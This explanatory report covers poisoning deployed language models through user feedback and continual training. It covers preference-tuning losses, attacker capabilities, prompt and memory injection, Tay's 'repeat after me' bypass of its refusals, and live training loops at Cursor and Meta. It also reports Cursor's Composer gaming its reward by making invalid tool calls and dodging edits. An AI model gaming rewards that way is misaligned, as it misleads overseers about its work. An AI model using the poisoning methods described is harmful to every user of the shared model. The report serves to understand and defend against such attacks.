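# Poisoning deployed AI models through user feedback and continual training

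## How does a deployed model learn from its users?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that the developer sets through training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well across a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that have gone through both stages.

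Post-training needs examples of good and bad answers, and a company with millions of users can collect them cheaply. Users rate answers, correct them, ask for another one, or leave. User feedback is any such signal that a developer trains on. An update cycle is one round of collecting feedback, retraining the model and releasing the result to everyone. The model's parameters normally stay fixed between updates, so a user who corrects a chatbot affects only that conversation, unless the developer later trains on it.

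Feedback poisoning is an attempt to exploit this loop by submitting ratings or conversations meant to change what the model learns in ways the developer did not intend. How much one person can change the model depends heavily on how the developer uses feedback to update its parameters.

### From the click to the changed model

When a user presses the thumbs-up button under an answer, the developer can collect the whole conversation along with the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rated answer, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Removing the link protects privacy, but presumably also makes it harder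 for whoever assembles the training data to notice that five hundred ratings came from one person. Anthropic could check for this before removing the link.

Companies publish little about what happens next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one of the fuller accounts, describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The service logged millions of conversations, far more than Meta could train on. Software first removed conversations that failed privacy and safety rules. A sampling step then turned each remaining prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together) and dropped prompts that were too close to others. Further rules controlled the mix, limiting each character to 3 percent of the conversations. Meta did this for variety, but removing near-duplicates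 should also weaken a crude attack that repeats one prompt hundreds of times.

Hired annotators then read conversations, ranked alternative answers, flagged needless refusals and rewrote poor replies. Their rankings supplied the main training signal. Users' own behaviour had a smaller role. Meta trained classifiers to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or a heart, write a comment, or carry on talking within ten minutes. It ended up using only the predictors for thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help choose which answers to train on, because behavioural data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

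Nie and colleagues built part of the training set by having a model write several answers to each logged prompt. They scored the answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict how well people would rate an answer, and added the best one to the set if its score passed a threshold. After training, they tested each new version with standard benchmarks, side-by-side human comparisons and a seven-day A/B test that typically sent 10 percent of traffic to the new model and 10 percent to the old one.

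This can go wrong without an attacker, as it did with version 12. The reward model scored that version's answers higher than its predecessor's on 70.7 percent of prompts from user traffic but on only 43.7 percent of prompts from internal testers, and in the live test one measure of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Training had led the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scored unreliably. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. The same thing could happen if somebody planted an error in the reward model, because the chat model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

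After developers deploy a version of a model, they use its conversations with users to train the next one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes this kind of training as an ongoing process rather than an algorithm run once.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot directly on heart reactions. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples in which 10 percent had hearts. An attacker's hearts therefore compete with at most 100,000 others, and the many unrated messages do little to dilute them. The final training combined this reward model, weighted at 0.1 or 0.3, with one for helpfulness (0.7) and one for safety (0.3). In a live test, the higher weight raised the rate of hearts by 28 percent, but it also taught the model to end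 conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in the hearts data and relied on the safety reward to offset them.

OpenAI combines training signals in much the same way. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update went through OpenAI's pre-release checks (offline tests, hands-on use by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test), but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

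### What developers collect and how they train on it

Explicit feedback is what a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from behaviour, such as keeping a suggested edit, asking for a new answer, or coming back the next day, though Han and colleagues count even a heart reaction as implicit. Developers can also use the text of the conversation, since a reply like "that's not what I asked" contains a judgement that software can extract. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) lists several datasets drawn from chat logs, including WildFeedback, which turns conversations into pairs of better and worse answers.

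When users edit a model's answer, they write the improved version themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use an edit: training the model to reproduce the edited text, or treating the edited text as preferred to the model's original.

The simplest training method is imitation. The developer picks answers that seem good, discards the rest, and trains the model to make the chosen answers more likely, as in pretraining. Preference tuning also uses the rejected answers, training the model to make them less likely and the approved ones more likely.

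In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually comes from a reward model. In the standard method, summarised in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), people compare two answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point. Because the reward model gives similar answers similar scores, a rating can affect answers that nobody has rated. A developer can also use the rating itself as the reward. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on stored answers, with +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. This matched a leading preference-tuning method on every model tested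 except the 30-billion-parameter Llama.

### The two preference-tuning losses

Most experiments on feedback poisoning use either DPO or KTO. Each method defines a loss, a number that training is designed to minimize.

DPO (direct preference optimization), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, learns from pairs: one prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected one:

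$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. So $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong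 order produce the largest changes.

A product rarely yields neat pairs, because most users see one answer and rate it or don't. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it) learns from single answers marked good or bad. It pushes a good answer's $r_\theta$ above a moving reference point and a bad answer's below it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

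The symbols $x$, $y$, $\sigma$ and $r_\theta$ mean the same as before, and $\beta$ again limits drift in practice. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r_\theta$ over the model's own answers (its KL divergence from the reference model), so it measures how far the model has moved overall. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad answers, and $\lambda_y$ is the one that applies to answer $y$. A change that raises $r_\theta$ for all answers alike also raises $z_0$ and gains nothing, so the model has to learn what is specific to the good answers.

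Two properties matter for poisoning. The first is that the rarer label can be given more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise this, and with one good answer for every ten bad ones, they recommend making $\lambda_D$ 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. Each rare click then counts for more, as it does with Meta's adjustment for hearts.

The other property is how each method handles users who disagree about the same two answers. With equal weights, KTO moves towards the majority's choice. DPO usually does too, but Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it can favour the minority's answer if the reference model already leans strongly that way. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 60–40 split, their condition requires the minority's answer to be about 58 times as likely as the majority's under the reference model. With a 90–10 split, it must be about 3.5 billion times as likely. Honest users therefore outvote an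 attacker fairly reliably when they rate the same answers, but they offer much less protection on an obscure prompt that only the attacker rates.

### What the attacker controls

A training record in these methods consists of a prompt, an answer and a rating. An ordinary user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to define an "unprivileged attacker", and notes that earlier work on poisoning preference data typically assumed an attacker who controls both the prompt and the answer. A stronger attacker of this kind, such as an insider or a dataset supplier, can write a false answer like "the moon landing took place in 1971" and attach a thumbs-up. A user has to get the model to produce that answer at least some of the time, and then reward it.

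The American standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attackers who control training data from attackers who can only send queries to a finished model. A user whose ratings feed into training falls somewhere between the two. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with AI models, describes how such a user could poison a model by repeatedly drawing out an undesirable answer and giving it a thumbs-up, without access to the developer's internal systems.

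The developer, not the user, decides which records to sample, which training method to use and how much weight a thumbs-up gets relative to everything else. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that many studies assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which a chatbot's user would usually have to guess. An attacker with more accounts can contribute more records but has no more control over each one.

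Still, users can partly get around the limit on writing answers. They can ask the model to repeat a given sentence. If a product trains on user edits, they can write the answer themselves, which puts anyone with an account in nearly the same position as the privileged attacker.

### What the attacker might want

The most obvious aim is to implant a false belief, as Hillel and colleagues tried to do with an invented animal and fake financial news. An attacker might instead want the model to consistently favour one ideology or one company's products, which is harder to spot because no single answer need be false. Attackers could also try to make the model unsafe, for example by getting it to write code with security holes or by creating a trigger phrase that switches off its refusals. Some may only want to cause general damage, and would upvote nonsense and downvote good answers on every subject.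 Others could downvote every helpful answer on one subject until the model refuses legitimate requests about it.

Some of these aims are probably harder to achieve than others. General damage should show up in the benchmarks that developers run before a release, whereas a single false claim about an obscure subject would not change those scores. Han and colleagues noticed that honest users rarely reward a refusal even when refusing is right, so their feedback helps an attacker who wants a laxer model and hinders one who wants more refusals.

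### Training, retrieval and memory

People also use the word "poisoning" for attacks that don't change a model's parameters. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use it only for tampering with training data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. The press and companies use it even more loosely.

Microsoft (2026) named a marketing trick "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Companies hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks one, it sends their assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The instruction goes into that user's stored memory, a set of notes that the assistant rereads in later conversations, so other users' assistants are unaffected.

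Prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction while it works, either typed by the user or planted in a web page or document that the model reads. Search results can mislead a chatbot even without instructions, because it repeats what it finds. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) examined chatbots that cited Kremlin disinformation. They attributed the citations to gaps in the available information rather than to manipulation.

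Web pages can also influence a model's parameters if a developer collects them for pretraining. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the pro-Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. This poisons the training data itself, but it doesn't require user feedback.

| Route | Where the attacker's material sits | Who is affected | What undoes it |
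|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback poisoning | Shared parameters, after an update | Every user | Return to an earlier version, or retraining |
| Web pages in pretraining data | Shared parameters | Every user | A full retrain, according to DFRLab |
| Misleading search results | Pages that the chatbot looks up | Users whose questions bring up those pages | Removing or down-ranking the pages |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model is reading | Users whose sessions include the text | Removing the text |
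| Stored memory | One account's saved notes | One user | Deleting the note |

Damage from feedback can be easier to reverse than damage from pretraining, because the developer may have an older version of the model from before the damage. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version in April 2025. Rolling back only works if the developer notices the problem and knows which version is clean. Both are harder when an attack builds up slowly over several updates.

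The routes can also combine. If a planted instruction distorts an answer and the user gives that answer a thumbs-up, the whole exchange may enter the next training set. Anthropic's feedback records exclude raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but they can include text that a user has pasted into the conversation.

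## What happened to early chatbots that learned from their users?

Chatbots reused what their users typed long before large language models existed. The best known is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. The public evidence shows that users got Tay to repeat abuse on command, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that this changed its replies to anyone else. It therefore doesn't prove that users can teach a deployed chatbot vile opinions, though people often cite Tay as proof. Some less famous chatbots are better examples of users changing a shared system.

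### Four ways to reuse what people type

In the simplest case, the chatbot just repeats a user's words. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled that SmarterChild, an early chatbot, did this to keep people talking, and that pranksters had got a Coca-Cola bot to post lines from *Mein Kampf*. A public echo embarrasses the company but doesn't change the bot for the next user.

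A chatbot can also store what people type and reuse it with others. Cleverbot, a website by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, searches its past conversations for a line similar to the user's, then returns what a person once wrote in response. It often says that it is human, presumably because so many users have told it that they are human.

One abusive person can visibly change a small bot of this kind. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live. This is only an anecdote from an internet forum, but the hobbyist could read the bot's logs, which indicated that a single vitriolic user was responsible. The hobbyist left the bot running, and over several months the racism became rarer as the bot picked up other people's words, though it never quite stopped.

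SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot, let users teach it replies directly. A user typed a question and an answer, and other people who typed the same question could then receive that answer. In 2017, schools in Ireland warned parents that children were using this to attach insults to classmates' names, so that anyone who typed the name might get the insult. SimSimi's makers withdrew the app from Ireland. The children needed only one submission, since hardly anyone else was teaching SimSimi about the same classmate.

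Boyfriend Maker, a dating game for phones that appears to have used SimSimi's software, could reuse one player's vocabulary in chats with others. Apple removed the game, which was rated for ages four and up, from the App Store in November 2012 after reports of references to violent sex and paedophilia. Players' words probably reached other players, but this does not show that anyone attacked the game, since people were flirting with a virtual boyfriend and the software may also have drawn on song lyrics, film dialogue and other chat logs. A tamer version returned in April 2013 with a new age rating.

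Finally, a developer can retrain a model on its conversation logs, which is how feedback poisoning happens today. Public accounts of early chatbots rarely make clear whether developers retrained them.

Some designers had a person control what the bot learned from its users. ALICE, a chatbot built from hand-written rules, had a "botmaster" who read its conversations and wrote new replies. According to *Anatomy of ALICE*, software picked out common inputs that had no specific reply yet. Users could influence which inputs got attention, but they could not write the replies.

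### Tay's sixteen hours

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay's website, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), said the bot was built from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The site also said Tay would get smarter the more a person chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Read literally, that describes learning about one user, which need not affect anyone else. When BuzzFeed News asked how Tay learned, Kati London, who led its development, declined to explain and called it "part of the special sauce".

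Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, opened a thread about Tay at 11 a.m. and began baiting it. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, who wrote Exploring Possibility Space, later reconstructed the day from the forum and Twitter. By his account, users provoked Tay more or less at random for hours, which produced plenty of jokes but no lasting change in Tay. Then, at about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user found that the words "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever came next. Instructions appeared on /pol/ five minutes later.

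BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay declined to comment on such issues, but the same user then started the "repeat after me" game and got the remark. Tay evidently had some protection on its ordinary replies, which the repeat function bypassed. Users also sent in pictures of Hitler to abuse a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

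Microsoft's chatbot Tay signed off shortly after midnight, and the company began deleting Tay's worst tweets. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. Its first statement, which Snopes reproduces, treated the tweets as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A second statement blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and described "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He accepted responsibility for a "critical oversight" but did not identify the vulnerability. "Coordinated" seems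 fair for the people who shared instructions on 4chan, but others may have seen the trick on Twitter and copied it.

Microsoft switched Tay back on by accident on 30 March. According to Fortune (2016), the chatbot got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private.

### Did users teach Tay its views?

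BuzzFeed News reported that internet users fed Tay hateful language until it began to produce such language by itself. Security researchers have adopted this account. PromptRiskDB reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, that describes attackers using the repeat function to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language. Microsoft has encouraged the same interpretation by calling Tay a bot "whose learning capabilities were corrupted by trolls" in a description of one of its events.

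If Tay learned abuse from its users, it must have kept what they typed, and the stored text must then have affected its replies to other people. Most of the famous tweets don't show either. The Verge searched Tay's timeline and found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of text that users had told Tay to repeat. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on a security blog, examined tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that dictation almost always explained the objectionable ones. However, the post gives no counts, and the examples its author had shared on Twitter were a small, non-random sample. It does explain why so many people believed otherwise. Users posted screenshots of Tay's last message and cropped out the command that had produced it.

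The first version of Thomas's Exploring Possibility Space post claimed that dictated text entered Tay's language system and came back in later conversations. Thomas then looked for an example, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day.

But users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive statements. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses another case, in which Tay answered a question about whether the Holocaust happened with "It was made up". The Verge also found hostile comments about the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner that nobody had asked Tay to repeat.

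These replies show that Tay could produce offensive text by itself, but not where the text came from. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, and Tay could have picked up the same phrases and associations from that data before any troll talked to it. On launch day, Tay made a crude remark about Taylor Swift to an MIT Technology Review reporter with little provocation. That fits this explanation, although trolls were active that day too. Thomas thought the Gervais answer was ordinary garbling, with loosely related names fitted into a stock sentence.

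Tay was also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now", and it both praised and insulted Jenner. If thousands of abusive messages had shifted Tay's replies in one direction, its answers on these subjects should have grown steadily more hostile. A bot that picks from a large stock of phrases would produce such a mixture whether the phrases came from Microsoft's original data or from that day's users.

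Tay's design is the strongest reason to think it may have learned abusive language from its users. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, report that Tay was based on XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, and that both could store and search conversations and use them to rank possible replies. If Tay added new tweets to that store during the day, it could have repeated one user's abuse to another by the evening. Neff and Nagy do not argue that this happened. They studied how people perceived Tay and say they are not trying to explain why it became antisocial. CNN reported that Microsoft's filtering did not seem to cover what Tay picked up after launch, but this appears to be an inference from Tay's tweets.

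So the repeat function probably accounts for most of the worst messages. Some learning across users is possible, but unproven.

Microsoft could have settled the question by publishing Tay's logs, but it never did. The logs would show whether Tay's answers to the same neutral prompt changed over the day, and whether an offensive phrase first came from a user or from the original data. Microsoft also did not disclose whether Tay learned across users or only within one person's conversations, how often it updated, whether dictated text entered its memory, or how many accounts took part in the attack.

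The origin of Tay's repeat function is uncertain. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that Microsoft had reused ALICE's open-source rules and forgotten to remove one. The flyingpenguin post called this "scientific proof", which is too strong because the ALICE rules Thomas found echo text after "repeat this" but respond to "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, by refusing to play word games. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay called it a search engine with no AI in it. If so, users could change Tay only if Microsoft added their messages to the search index, which the commenter did not address.

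### XiaoIce, BabyQ and Lee Luda

XiaoIce had been running in China since 2014 and had tens of millions of users by 2016. Neff and Nagy quote the head of its development team as saying that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop", which implies that users' conversations shaped the system. Yet nothing like Tay's collapse had happened. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese platforms were less public, which gave trolls a smaller audience. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* adds that the platforms were monitored and censored. XiaoIce's record suggests that a chatbot can learn from a very large public without failing as Tay did, but it is little evidence of resistance to attack, because there is no sign that anyone organised an attack on the same scale.

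In the summer of 2017, XiaoIce and BabyQ, a chatbot by the Chinese company Turing Robot, got into political trouble on QQ, Tencent's messaging service. When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt and incompetent party could last. XiaoIce told users that its dream was to go to America. Tencent withdrew both bots and pointed out that outside companies supplied them. Users clearly provoked these answers, but it is unknown whether the bots had learned them from earlier users, since the lines could equally have come from text that the developers collected.

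Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, looked at first like a repeat of Tay. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. Some users tried to draw it into sexual conversations, and others received hateful remarks from it about gay and disabled people. Scatter Lab suspended it after about three weeks.

Lee Luda, however, selected its replies from a bank of about 100 million sentences, which Scatter Lab had taken from private messages before launch. People had uploaded those messages to another of the company's apps, Science of Love, which analysed their relationships. Lee Luda's users provoked the remarks, but the words came from people who mostly did not know they were helping to build a chatbot. Some replies contained real names and addresses. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab in April 2021. A filter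 on new conversations would not have prevented any of this, because the harmful text was already in the sentence bank.

### What researchers and designers changed

Three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), gave the fullest academic response to Tay in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They use the term "learning software" for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions, and argue that such software always has Tay's kind of weakness. Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay, but tests before release cannot cover what the program will become afterwards. Tay's developers may not have foreseen this particular attack, but the ethicists think they should have expected some unforeseen behaviour.

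Miller and colleagues set out four obligations. Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, for instance by regulating its conversations and using volunteers. A body like a university's ethics board should review learning software that deals with the public. Developers should be open about what they do not know about their system. They should also test and filter learning software more than they would ordinary software, and wait longer before letting it affect the public.

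They also wanted staff to monitor Tay closely during its first day and stop offensive messages before anyone saw them. Attackers would then have had no audience and would not have known whether they were succeeding. This is a good argument, but at 100 tweets a minute Microsoft would have needed either many reviewers or a much slower bot.

Miller and colleagues assume that Tay adopted its users' rhetoric, but the evidence does not establish this. If the repeat function was the main cause, Tay is a better example of poor testing than of the dangers of learning. The advice to check messages before they go out holds in either case.

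MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), by the computer scientist Kristian Hammond, lists the fixes people had already suggested for Tay: block certain terms, stop the bot from learning from a single user, keep newly learned material out of public posts, or have a person moderate its output. Hammond considered these useful but superficial, because Tay would still not understand what it was saying. Hammond wanted a bot that could recognise attempts to manipulate it, and that would name whoever had taught it a "fact" whenever it repeated that fact in public.

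These fixes address different problems. A list of blocked terms would have stopped many of the dictated slurs. Refusing to learn anything that only one user taught would not have stopped dictation, but it would have helped the hobbyist's bot and the children whose classmates were using SimSimi.

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, was released in December 2016 and relied heavily on blocking topics. Tay had some prepared answers, such as those about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, but Zo had many more. Fortune reported that Zo refused to discuss politics when someone asked about Donald Trump, and that it was available on only one messaging app at first.

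The blocks missed some replies they should have caught and also stopped harmless conversation. In July 2017 Zo told a reporter who had asked about healthcare that the Quran was very violent. A year later a critic found that it refused to respond to any mention of the Quran or the Middle East, however harmless, but would discuss Christianity. Nothing public shows that users had changed Zo, and one odd reply is not evidence that they had. Microsoft retired Zo in 2019.

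Developers can also freeze the model between updates, as is now normal, and filter conversations before training on them. Scatter Lab made a related change when it relaunched Lee Luda in 2022 with a model that wrote new sentences instead of choosing from people's private messages. That same year, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that gathered public feedback for later training. Delaying training gives the developer time to find an attack. It also makes attackers wait to learn whether their effort worked, so they lose the quick trial and error that helped Twitter users find "repeat after me" within a day.

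## Which AI products train on their users today, and how fast?

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, can release a retrained model several times a day. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, has updated a model daily on users' clicks, and Meta released new versions of its chat-character model about once a month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also train on what consumers type into their chatbots, but they disclose much less about how and when.

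### Cursor's two training loops

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next action and, if its confidence is high enough, shows the prediction as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

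$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. In this example, one insincere acceptance counts three times as much as one insincere rejection. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

Training then follows the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ so that the average reward $J$ rises:

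$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what the model does (make a suggestion or do nothing), $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model does it, and $R$ is the reward. Each update makes suggestions more likely if they earned a positive reward and less likely if they earned a negative one. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh reactions before the next update, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

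The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. Jackson and colleagues don't describe any test that a new version of Tab must pass before users get it.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar training loop that can produce a new version about every five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts all of the model's parameters and tests the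 result, including on its own CursorBench. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant regression.

Cursor has not published the full reward, but part of it depends on Composer's edits. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. The gains were modest, and Jackson and colleagues say the reward is so noisy that it takes large batches of data to see any progress.

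Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not missing code. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

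Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will react badly to a model that cheats. But this assumes that the reward captures what users want and that users react honestly. Even with honest users, Cursor caught the clarifying questions through its monitoring rather than through users' reactions.

Only some customers can influence these models. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions from people who turn Privacy Mode off, but does not train on data from those who turn it on. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, recorded the same rule in September 2026. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A version trained on one company's staff would draw on far fewer people, so each would have more influence over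 it.

Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The March account does not show whether Cursor still uses the five-hour loop for newer versions.

### Slower loops at Taobao, Tencent and Meta

*AIGQ* (2026) describes the language model that suggests search queries to shoppers on Taobao's homepage. The model is trained with a reward based on how often people click its suggestions, so shoppers contribute to its training by clicking. Updating the model daily raised the click rate throughout a ten-day A/B test.

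Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy learns from the code that programmers end up with. When it offers a completion, it records the text before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, software extracts whatever is now between the two recorded passages and treats it as the completion the model should have given. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) then use a language model to cut this text down to one short step. They also remove code with errors, passwords or malicious patterns, and reduce the share of edits that look statistically unusual, such as large pasted blocks.

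CodeBuddy's users write the target answers themselves, but the training data came from developers at Tencent Cloud, whom the company can identify. More than 10,000 of these developers used CodeBuddy each day, making an average of 273 requests each. The main training set was fixed at 50,000 samples, less than 2 percent of the number of requests in a single day. Over five months, as Dong and colleagues improved their data processing, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Acceptance rose by a similar amount when they gave the model to users outside the company, so what it had learned from the developers also reached people who supplied no training data.

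Meta's chat characters went through eight public versions between August 2024 and April 2025. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from users of the latest version and one on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts did 10.6 percent better on their measure of how deeply people engaged with the characters. This advantage from fresh data gives developers a commercial reason to shorten the update cycle.

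But they did not let users' reactions steer the chat model directly. People often ignored a clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups undervalued questions. Many ratings came at the end of a conversation, where they rewarded thanks and farewells. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied by type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so the predictor could score the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. Before release, each version had to pass automated safety tests and a review by testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour.

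### Hearts as a reward

Meta did try using such a signal as a direct reward for its general assistant, Meta AI. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret, and connected with long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs by checking which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback measure was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 percent higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5 percent higher odds, while thumbs-downs went with lower odds. Han and colleagues controlled for first-day use of the chatbot, but this remains a correlation. People who like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back, even if the hearted answers aren't why they return.

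The reward model they trained on these reactions takes up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimates the chance that the latest answer will get a heart. To check it, they used it to score ten earlier chat models' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those models had produced in live tests.

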